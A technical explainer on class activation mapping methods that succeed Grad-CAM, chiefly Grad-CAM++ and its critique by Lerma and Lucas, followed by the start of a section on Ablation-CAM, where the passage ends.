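# Successors to Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM

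## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and where it fails

Class activation mapping is a family of techniques for showing which parts of an image led a neural network to its answer. Given a photograph and a class such as "tiger cat", these techniques produce a heatmap, a coarse grid of numbers that software stretches over the photograph and colours so that bright areas mark the evidence for that class. They are used on convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. Training adjusts millions of parameters in such a network until its answers are right, without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat. A reader can learn almost nothing from those parameters about why one photograph counts as a cat and another does not, so a heatmap provides a partial explanation.

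Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is the best-known method of its family. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues released it as a preprint, *Grad-CAM* (2016), and presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017. Four successors appeared by 2021: Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. Each keeps most of Grad-CAM's procedure but changes how it weights parts of the network's internal signal to make the heatmap.

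### From image to class score

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides many small filters over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. $A^k$ denotes the k-th channel, and $A^k_{ij}$ is its value, or activation, at position (i, j). The patterns are edges and patches of colour in early layers and are closer to object parts in late layers. A function called ReLU usually follows each convolution and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a channel holds only zeros and positive values.

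The grids get smaller deeper in the network. VGG-16, a 2014 network used for tests in much of this literature, takes in 224 by 224 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions each.

From these channels the later layers compute one number per class, the class score or logit, written $y^c$ for class c. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

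$$p^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_d \exp(y^d)}$$

The result $p^c$ is the network's confidence in class c. Class scores of 5, 3 and 1 give confidences of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Confidence depends on the scores of every class, so it can rise because another class's score fell. It also levels off near 100 per cent. If the leading score rises from 5 to 15, confidence passes 99.99 per cent, and a further point of score hardly changes it. In this state, called saturation, the input still matters, but small changes to it have almost no effect on the output.

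Networks differ in how they compute class scores from channels. VGG-16 feeds all the channels into several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Other networks use global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its average value, and then a single linear layer. This pooling made the first class activation maps possible.

### The original class activation map

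Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a preprint that became a conference paper in 2016, noticed that global average pooling makes the class score easy to take apart. With Z positions in each channel, the score is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $w^c_k$ is the weight that training has given to channel k for class c in the final linear layer. The order of the sums makes no difference, so the same score is also the average, over all positions, of

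$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

This grid $M^c$ is the class activation map, or CAM, and enlarging it to the size of the image gives a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero, so the average of the grid's values is exactly the score that the network computed, and each value measures its position's contribution to that score.

This method required changing the network. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The share of images for which the top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGGnet and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9 per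 cent. The heatmaps therefore described the modified, somewhat less accurate networks rather than the originals.

### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of trained weights

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map from a network that they did not have to alter. In VGG-16 no single trained weight connects a channel to a class, so they took one from the gradient. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the activation of channel k at position (i, j) rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over all positions of the channel:

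$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This single number is the channel weight. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then enlarges the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the photograph. The whole procedure takes one forward pass through the network and one partial backward pass, which computes the gradients.

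The ReLU restricts the map to positions that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative positions probably belong to other objects in the image. When they drew boxes around the map's bright regions, leaving out the ReLU raised the share of wrong boxes on ImageNet from about 60 to 75 per cent.

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, with these invented activations and gradients:

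| Position | $A^1$ | Gradient, channel 1 | $A^2$ | Gradient, channel 2 | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.8 | 0 |
| Average gradient (the weight) | | **0.4** | | **−0.2** | | |

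Activity in channel 1 raises the class score, while activity in channel 2 lowers it. The heatmap is brightest at the top left, where only channel 1 is active, and dark at the bottom right, where the ReLU has set a negative value to zero. The class score is three times as sensitive to channel 1's activation at the top right as at the bottom left, but Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the same weight, 0.4.

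Averaging the gradients loses nothing on a network with global average pooling, because the gradient there is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position. Grad-CAM's weights are then CAM's weights divided by a constant, which disappears when software rescales the map for display, so Grad-CAM reproduces CAM apart from the ReLU. On VGG-16, the gradients differ from position to position, and averaging discards the differences. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes around the current activations, which need not match a channel's total contribution. Selvaraju and colleagues accordingly described the weight as a partial linearisation of the layers above. Unlike CAM's, the values of a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 do not in general average out to the class score, and the formula does not guarantee that a channel with twice the weight matters twice as much.

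### The complaints

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, reported two problems with Grad-CAM's maps. When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, such as a group of dogs, Grad-CAM often highlights some and misses others. When it contains a single object, Grad-CAM often highlights only part of it, as in their examples of a snake and a bird. They attributed these problems to Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients, which gives a small weight to a channel that is active at only a few positions.

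Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen a similar problem when they used Grad-CAM to help train a system that outlines objects. The map of two people covered their faces but not their clothes, and some thin bicycles did not show at all. They suggested that faces were the most distinctive part of a person, and that a 14 by 14 grid was too coarse for a bicycle frame.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead criticized the use of gradients, which are noisy and can vanish under saturation, so that an important channel gets a weight near zero. The paper wrote Grad-CAM's formula with the gradient of the confidence, which would vanish where softmax flattens near its maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score before softmax, so for their version the saturation objection applies only to flat regions inside the network, such as the zero region of a ReLU.

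Wang and colleagues also described a problem they called false confidence, in which a channel with a high weight may add little to the score. For one photograph of an animal, they picked three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and for each channel kept only the part of the image it highlighted. The channel with the largest weight, which covered the animal's head, raised the target score least. This shows that the mismatch can happen, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often.

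Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, likewise gave the criticism of gradient-based methods as their reason for abandoning gradients.

The last complaint, made by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *LayerCAM*, is that the final convolutional layer is too coarse to locate an object precisely. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM gives poor maps there. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps located the object progressively worse at shallower layers.

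Each of the four successors addresses some of these complaints. In the table, WACV is the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision, and CVPR is the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition.

| Method | Date | Authors | Where the weight comes from | Complaint addressed | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Preprint October 2017; WACV 2018 | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Weighted sum of the positive gradients in a channel | Repeated objects missed; objects partly covered | One forward, one backward |
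| Ablation-CAM | WACV 2020 | Desai and Ramaswamy | Change in the class score when the channel is set to zero | Unreliable and vanishing gradients | One forward, then the remaining layers once per channel |
| Score-CAM | Preprint October 2019; CVPR workshop 2020 | Wang and colleagues | Network's output for the image masked by the channel | Vanishing gradients; high weight with little effect | One forward, then one full forward pass per channel |
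| LayerCAM | 2021 | Jiang and colleagues | Positive gradient at each position separately | Coarse last layer; poor maps from earlier layers | One forward, one backward |

One extra pass per channel adds up to 512 extra passes for each heatmap at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. LayerCAM, unlike the other three successors, does not use a single weight for each channel.

### Faithful, well placed, or well liked

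Papers in this field often call a new map "better" without specifying how. The word can mean that the map shows more accurately what the network used for its output (faithfulness), that it better covers the object people have marked in the image (localisation), or that viewers prefer it or trust it more. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful and that a faithful map can reveal the network's use of an unwanted shortcut.

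Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a VGG-16 network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, and the network had learned to use that difference. After they balanced the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. If the first network's heatmap had highlighted the white coat and stethoscope instead, most viewers would have been satisfied and missed the fault.

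Selvaraju and colleagues tested the three properties in separate experiments. To test localisation, they drew a box around the largest bright region and compared it with the marked object. When only the network's first guess counted, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 failed on 56.5 per cent of ImageNet images and CAM on its modified network failed on 57.2 per cent, but CAM did slightly better when five guesses were allowed.

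In a human evaluation, 43 online workers saw a visualisation of one of two objects in a photograph and were asked which object it depicted. They were right 61 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent with guided backpropagation, an older technique that draws fine pixel-level detail. However, the 61 per cent figure is for the heatmap multiplied by a guided-backpropagation image, so it is weak evidence about the plain heatmap.

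The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image, recording how the class score changed, and checking whether the heatmap ranked the regions in the same order. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did best of the three, but its agreement was still low, since a perfect match would score 1.

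Even in a small experiment, one of these measures can improve while another gets worse. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every gradient with its absolute value, the boxes improved by about 1.5 percentage points, but the researchers thought the maps looked a bit worse. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made the general point in *Grad-CAM++* that neither overlap with boxes nor human ratings necessarily reflect the factors behind the network's decision.

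The criticisms of Grad-CAM also concern different questions. Vanishing gradients and heavily weighted channels that add nothing to the score are criticisms of its faithfulness. The coarseness of the last layer mostly matters to people who want outlines, such as the users Jiang and colleagues had in mind, who train systems to find objects from image labels alone. A heatmap that highlights only part of an object is harder to categorise. If the network recognised the snake by its head, a map highlighting only the head is correct, and a map of the whole snake is a worse explanation however well it fits the box. If the rest of the body also raised the score, Grad-CAM has left something out. The heatmap alone can't distinguish these cases; doing so requires changing the image or the network and measuring the class score again.

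## Grad-CAM++: weighting gradients so that small and repeated objects count

Chattopadhyay and colleagues invented an example to show how Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients can make it miss objects. A network has to decide whether an image contains a certain object. Three of its channels respond, each a grid of 80 positions with a 1 where the channel detects something and a 0 elsewhere. The channels' footprints, meaning the number of positions where each is active, are 15, 4 and 2. The channels might be responding to a large, a medium-sized and a small copy of the object, or to three parts of one object. The gradient of the class score is 1 at every active position and 0 at every inactive one.

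Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all 80 positions, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The three active areas don't overlap, so each area's brightness equals its channel's weight. Rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 gives the second area a brightness of 0.27 and the third 0.13, and a viewer could easily mistake the third for background. Yet a small rise at any of the 21 active positions would raise the score by the same amount.

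This result depends on the zero gradients at inactive positions. If the class score were the sum of all the activations, the gradient would be 1 at all 80 positions of every channel, active or not, and Grad-CAM would weight the three channels equally. A channel's footprint also has no effect on its weight with global average pooling. The fault in the example can arise only in networks whose gradient tends to be larger where the channel is active.

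### A coefficient for every position

Grad-CAM++ makes two changes to the channel weight. It multiplies the gradient at each position by a separate coefficient, $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$, and it replaces every negative gradient by zero before adding, a step called positive-gradient clipping:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Here $Y^c$ is a smooth, increasing function of the class score. The rest of the procedure is the same as in Grad-CAM. Each position has its own coefficient, but the sum combines them into one weight per channel, and Grad-CAM++ still multiplies the whole channel by that weight to produce the heatmap.

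In the example, suitable coefficients are easy to guess. With 1/15 at each active position of the first channel, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third, every weight comes to 1 and the three areas are equally bright. Real channels hold a range of values and their gradients vary too, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed a general rule. They required of any network what holds exactly under global average pooling, that the score is a weighted sum of the channels' totals:

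$$Y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Substituting the formula for $w^c_k$, without its ReLU, gives an equation that contains the coefficients. To isolate one of them, they differentiated both sides with respect to a single activation:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{a,b}\alpha^{kc}_{ab}\,D_{ab} + \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,D'_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the first derivative of $Y^c$ with respect to the activation at position (i, j) of channel k, and $D'_{ij}$ is the second derivative. The first sum still contains the coefficients of the whole channel. They differentiated again with respect to the same activation, which in their calculation left only the coefficient for position (i, j), and rearranged:

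$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}\displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

This formula would be useless if $Y^c$ were the class score itself. A network like VGG-16, built from convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, is piecewise linear: when an activation changes slightly, the score moves along a straight line. The second and third derivatives of a straight line are zero, so the coefficient would be 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead chose $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$, where $S^c$ is the class score. Write g for the gradient of $S^c$ at position (i, j). Each differentiation then multiplies the exponential by g, so the first three derivatives are $\exp(S^c)\,g$, $\exp(S^c)\,g^2$ and $\exp(S^c)\,g^3$. The exponential cancels:

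$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

Only the ordinary gradient remains, so Grad-CAM++ needs one backward pass, like Grad-CAM. The formula looks more complicated than it is. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, divided the top and bottom by $g^2$:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

Implementations set the coefficient to zero where g is zero, which doesn't affect the map because the coefficient multiplies a gradient of zero. The channel weights still contain the factor $\exp(S^c)$, but it is the same for every channel, so it cancels when software rescales the map.

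### The closed form on the footprint example

In the example, the sum of a channel's activations is its footprint F. Leaving out the common exponential factor, the channel's weight is gF / (2 + gF). The example has g = 1, but other gradients are just as possible:

| Gradient g at active positions | Weight, footprint 15 | Weight, footprint 4 | Weight, footprint 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 7.0 : 2.0 : 1 |
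| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 4.7 : 1.8 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.1 : 1.0 : 1 |

Grad-CAM gives the three areas brightnesses in the ratio 7.5 : 2 : 1 whatever the gradient g, so the smallest area is 13 per cent as bright as the largest. With g = 1, Grad-CAM++ partly evens out the weights and raises that figure to 57 per cent. With g = 0.01, it makes almost no correction.

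The size of the correction depends on how the product of the gradient and the channel's total activation compares with 2. When the product is much larger than 2, the coefficient is close to one over the product, which evens out the footprints in this example. When the product is much smaller, every coefficient is close to one half, and a constant factor doesn't affect the heatmap.

Every active position in the example also holds exactly 1, so a channel's footprint equals its total activation. A channel with 7.5 at two positions has the same total as a channel with 1 at fifteen positions, so the formula gives both the same coefficient when the gradient is the same. In a real network, the formula therefore reduces the weight of channels with a large total, including those that respond strongly to something small.

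### Faults in the derivation

Lerma and Lucas found that the derivation is flawed. It starts from a single equation for each class. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels of 196 positions, so that equation has 100,352 unknown coefficients and infinitely many solutions. Almost any set of numbers can be scaled to satisfy it. Using the same number at every position usually works, which gives Grad-CAM's plain average. The equation is therefore no reason to prefer unequal coefficients to equal ones.

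Chattopadhyay and colleagues got a unique answer only because they treated the coefficients as constants when they differentiated, but their final formula shows that the coefficients depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compared this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ for $\alpha$ by differentiating both sides with $\alpha$ held fixed, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$.

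Even with constant coefficients, the differentiation leaves out terms. Changing one activation can alter the gradient at every other position and in every other channel, so the correct derivative includes a mixed second derivative for each of them. These terms are too large to ignore because, with the exponential, the mixed derivative for two positions with gradients $g$ and $h$ is $\exp(S^c)\,gh$, which is of the same order as the term the derivation keeps. Lerma and Lucas worked out the full expression, which does not isolate a single coefficient.

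They also pointed out that adding a linear function of the activations to $Y^c$ leaves its second and third derivatives unchanged, so the procedure would give the same coefficients for the old and the new $Y^c$, although one set cannot satisfy both starting equations.

The footprint example confirms that the closed form does not solve the equation it came from. With g = 1, multiplying each channel's weight by its total and adding the results gives 15 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.50, or about 16.9. The right-hand side of the starting equation is therefore 16.9 times $\exp(S^c)$ instead of $\exp(S^c)$. A wrong common factor does not harm a heatmap, but this equation was also the only argument for the relative sizes of the coefficients.

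The choice of the exponential is a separate problem. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reasoned that $Y^c$ could be any smooth increasing function of the class score. By that reasoning $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is equally suitable for any positive number $\lambda$, and Lerma and Lucas showed that it leads to a different formula:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

For the example with g = 0.01, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ratio 7.0 : 2.0 : 1, and setting it to 100 gives 1.8 : 1.3 : 1. How much Grad-CAM++ brightens a small object therefore depends on $\lambda$, and the derivation gives no reason to set $\lambda$ to 1. The brightening also depends on the scale of the network's scores. If every class score were ten times larger, the network would rank the classes in the same order and Grad-CAM's rescaled map would stay the same, but the Grad-CAM++ map would change.

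### The coefficients in VGG-16

A formula with a faulty derivation can still be useful in practice, so Lerma and Lucas also measured the coefficients at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a sample image, the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53, excluding zeros and outliers. They were also close to 0.5 across 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the ImageNet categories.

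This range is far too narrow to even out footprints of 15 and 2. That would take coefficients that differ by a factor of 7.5, while 0.48 and 0.53 differ by about a tenth. VGG-16's activations are never negative at this layer, so a coefficient can exceed 0.5 only where the gradient is negative, and clipping sets those gradients to zero. Excluding outliers, the coefficients that affected the heatmap for the sample image lay in an even narrower range, between about 0.48 and 0.50.

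The likely reason is the number of channels. A channel's gradient multiplied by its total activation is roughly its contribution to the class score, and is exactly that in a network with global average pooling. When several hundred channels add up to a score of, say, 20, few of them contribute close to 2.

A few coefficients were very large in magnitude. The sample image produced values of −83.78 and 42.94, and the extremes over the 10,000 photographs were about −1,398,101 and 559,241. Such values appear when the product of gradient and total activation is close to −2, which makes the denominator nearly zero. Lerma and Lucas could think of no reason for a position to matter so much in that case and called the calculation numerically unstable.

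The instability should not affect the finished map as long as the software clips negative gradients to zero. When activations are zero or more, a product near −2 requires a negative gradient, so clipping cancels the huge coefficient. The instability can affect the map if someone removes the clipping or reads the channels before their ReLU, where activations can be negative.

### What clipping does to a channel's weight

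If the coefficients hardly vary, clipping negative gradients must account for most of the difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM. The coefficients, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed for the footprint example, therefore have little effect in VGG-16. Clipping does change VGG-16's maps, but it would leave the footprint example's weights at 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80 because none of the gradients there is negative.

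Clipping matters when a channel has gradients of both signs. In the 2 by 2 case used earlier for Grad-CAM's arithmetic, the two channels had weights of 0.4 and −0.2. Clipping the gradients before averaging leaves the first weight at 0.4 and changes the second to 0.025. The resulting maps, rescaled so that the brightest position is 1, are:

| Position | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM with clipping | Grad-CAM++ |
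|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top right | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Bottom left | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bottom right | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The top right more than doubles in brightness because the second channel no longer subtracts from it. The bottom right now has some brightness, although only the second channel is active there and more activity at that position would lower the score. The second channel's one positive gradient is at the top left, where the channel is silent. (Grad-CAM++ departs further from clipped Grad-CAM here than it usually would in VGG-16, because the invented products reach 4.8.)

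After clipping, no channel can have a negative weight, so channels can only add to the map and the final ReLU has nothing to remove. The bright area therefore tends to grow. Clipping can also give a substantial weight to a channel whose positive and negative gradients would nearly cancel in Grad-CAM's average. Both effects would make a map cover more of an object, regardless of the area each channel covers.

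Subtracting channels with negative gradients can be useful when an image contains another class, but clipping prevents it. Lerma and Lucas gave the usual intuition for clipping, which is that negative gradients mark features of another class, such as a cat when the user is looking for a dog. Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to cats' ears. In a Grad-CAM map for "dog", the ear channel can have a negative weight and darken the cat's head, where the fur channel is also active. With clipping, the ear channel can't subtract, so the cat's head stays as bright as the fur channel makes it.

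Tests on photographs of a single object would not reveal this drawback. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly cautioned that, because most ImageNet images contain only one class, the better boxes in their test with absolute gradients do not fully reflect how well the maps separate classes. Clipping more clearly reduces faithfulness, because it leaves out negative gradients, which are part of how the score responds to the channels.

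### Measuring the two changes separately

To find out how much each change contributes, Lerma and Lucas compared Grad-CAM++ with ordinary Grad-CAM and with Grad-CAM+, their name for a version of Grad-CAM that clips the gradients but has no coefficients. They had found this version in existing software, labeled "Grad-CAM", so some comparisons between "Grad-CAM" and Grad-CAM++ may have involved two nearly identical methods.

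For each photograph they multiplied the pixels by the rescaled heatmap, which darkens the areas that the map treats as unimportant, and fed the result to the network. They then divided the confidence obtained with one method's map by the confidence obtained with the other's. From the 10,000 ImageNetV2 photographs they kept the 4,219 for which the network had more than 50 per cent confidence in the right class, and they took the geometric mean of the ratios. A result of 1.24 means that confidence was typically 24 per cent higher with the first method's map. They ran the comparison once with gradients of the class score and once with gradients of the confidence:

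| Comparison | Class-score gradients | Confidence gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Clipped Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against clipped Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On this test Grad-CAM++ improves on Grad-CAM, in line with the better average-drop scores that Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported. Clipping provides most of the gain. On a log scale, where the multiplied ratios become sums, clipping accounts for 0.15 of the total gain of 0.21 with class-score gradients and 0.22 of 0.24 with confidence gradients.

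The word "equivalent" in their paper's title fits the second column better than the first. With class-score gradients, the coefficients added 6 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance over 4,219 images. The effect also varied a good deal between images. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 0.41, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the two maps led to clearly different confidences on many photographs. With confidence gradients, the standard deviation was 0.11, a factor of about 1.1.

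Outlying channels, with coefficients outside the range of 0.48 to 0.53, may explain why a difference remains. A channel that adds several points to the class score would be one of them, with a coefficient well below one half. Such channels are rare, but they have the largest weights and affect the map most. Gradients of the confidence are smaller when the confidence is already high, which would bring even these channels' coefficients closer to one half.

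Chattopadhyay and colleagues had themselves tested Grad-CAM++ without clipping. They used each method's map to mask the image, and the method whose mask reduced the network's confidence less won. Grad-CAM++ won on 26 per cent of images and Grad-CAM on 74 per cent. Lerma and Lucas cited this test as evidence that Grad-CAM++ needs the clipping, and their own comparison showed that clipping without the coefficients produced most of the improvement.

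The 26 per cent is lower than near-constant coefficients would suggest. If every coefficient were one half, Grad-CAM++ without clipping would produce the same map as Grad-CAM, and neither method would win more often. Something in the coefficients must have made the maps worse. The extreme values may be one cause, because without clipping they multiply negative gradients instead of zeros. The formula also gives coefficients above one half to negative gradients and below one half to positive ones, which lowers the weight of any channel that has both. The test therefore shows that the coefficients can make the maps worse when nothing removes the negative gradients, but not how much of the gain over Grad-CAM comes from clipping.

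Lerma and Lucas's evidence is also limited. They measured the coefficients in one network and compared the maps on photographs that the network classified with confidence. They did not separately test images with several objects of the same class, which were the main reason for inventing Grad-CAM++. In a network with fewer channels or larger class scores, the products could be big enough for the coefficients to matter. They recommended repeating the comparison on other networks and datasets.

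### One name, several formulas

Published software does not always follow the closed form exactly. tf_keras_vis, a visualisation library for the Keras framework, computes the coefficients from the closed form, then divides them by their sum in each channel. In the footprint example, the resulting coefficients are exactly 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, so the three channels get equal weights for any value of g, as the closed form was supposed to ensure.

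In a real network, when nearly all the coefficients are close to one half, the division instead makes each one roughly one over the number of positions with a non-zero gradient. The result is clipped Grad-CAM again if the gradient is non-zero almost everywhere, but a full correction for the footprint if it is non-zero only where the channel is active. However, clipping no longer protects the map from the instability, because the sum includes coefficients at positions with negative gradients, and an extreme value there can reduce the whole channel's weight to almost nothing.

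MONAI, a library for medical imaging, leaves out the division but changes the denominator. The closed form multiplies the channel's total activation by the cube of the gradient at one position. MONAI instead multiplies each activation by the cube of its own gradient and sums the products. The two agree on the footprint example, where all active positions have the same gradient. They differ in the 2 by 2 case, where the closed form gives the first channel's bottom-left position a coefficient of 0.31 and MONAI's version gives it 0.02.

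A third library, AUCMEDI, also for medical images, differentiates the network's output three times instead of using the closed form, then divides the coefficients by their sum. A study that reports results "with Grad-CAM++" may have used any of these formulas, so its findings may not apply to the others.

### After the critique

Researchers were building on the Grad-CAM++ coefficients before anyone had examined them closely. In *Smooth Grad-CAM++*, Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019) added random noise to several copies of an image, averaged the first, second and third derivatives over the copies, and put the averages into the coefficient formula. Their printed formula has the first derivative in the numerator, where the Grad-CAM++ formula has the second. They supported the method with a few example pictures made with VGG-16, in which the new map covered more of a water bird's legs and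 more of a dog. They did not measure faithfulness or localisation.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to Lerma and Lucas, and the original explanation is still in use. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes a new class activation method, credits Grad-CAM++'s higher-order derivative terms with better localisation. *MalariAI* (2026), which describes a system for classifying malaria parasites in blood smears, uses Grad-CAM++ because its second- and third-order terms are supposed to give each location a more accurate weight. It also says that Grad-CAM tends to favour the location with the highest gradient. MalariAI's descriptions of the two methods don't match their formulas. Both methods multiply a whole channel by one number, so no location is brighter because of its own gradient.

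The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that higher-order gradients may make Grad-CAM++ numerically unstable. The instability is real, but it comes from a denominator that can approach zero, and the closed form contains no higher-order gradients. The measurements better support Eshghi and colleagues' description of Grad-CAM++ as a weighted combination of positive derivatives.

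Lerma and Lucas thought that weighting positions separately might still work with a numerically stable and properly justified formula. ShapleyCAM, a later method that Eshghi and colleagues include in their review, uses second derivatives on a different basis. It combines them with gradients to approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

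## Ablation-CAM: removing a channel to see what it contributed

Grad-CAM++ combines gradients differently from Grad-CAM but still depends on them, and a channel's gradients may not match its total contribution to the class score. Desai and Ramaswamy proposed measuring that contribution directly by ablation, which means setting the channel to zero and rerunning the rest of the network.

The gradient and the total contribution differ most under saturation, when an output barely responds to small changes in an input that matters. Suppose an output equals an activation a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a). If a is 3, moving it to 2.9 or 3.1 leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero. Setting a to zero, however, lowers the output from 1 to 0. A weight taken from the gradient would be zero and the heatmap would be black, even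 though the output depends entirely on a.

### One channel at a time

Ablation-CAM works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image, and store the channels of the chosen layer and the class score $y^c$.
2. Set channel k to zero at every position, leave the other channels alone, and run only the layers above. The result is a new class score, $y^c_k$.
3. Record the fall, $y^c - y^c_k$.
4. Restore the channel and repeat for every other channel.
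5. Turn the falls into channel weights, add up the weighted channels and apply a ReLU, as in Grad-CAM.

The drop in the class score is positive if the channel supported the class and negative if the score rises without it. Zero is a reasonable replacement value after a ReLU because a channel is already zero wherever its pattern is absent.

Desai and Ramaswamy first wrote the weight as a slope, the fall in score per unit of the channel's size:

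$$w^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{\lVert A^k \rVert}$$

The norm $\lVert A^k \rVert$ is a single number for the overall size of the channel's activations. This slope resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the current activations down to zero. The form they used in practice divides by the original class score:

$$w^c_k = \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{y^c}$$

The two forms can produce different heatmaps. The slope form divides the fall in class score by the channel's norm, which varies from channel to channel. The practical form divides it by the original class score, which is the same for every channel, so the division has no effect once software rescales the map. The weight is then proportional to the fall, and a strongly active channel gets a larger weight as well as having a larger activation. Suppose a network with global average pooling has two channels with the same trained weight,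 each active at one position, with activations of 2 and 1. The first contributes twice as much to the score, and the original class activation map makes it twice as bright. The practical form of Ablation-CAM also gives it twice the weight, which makes it four times as bright. The slope form gives both channels the same weight, so the first is only twice as bright.

Dividing by the class score also reverses the signs of the weights when the score is negative. If the score is −2 and removing a channel lowers it to −3, the fall is 1 and the weight is −0.5, even though the channel supports the class. Channels that count against the class get positive weights, so the heatmap highlights the wrong regions.

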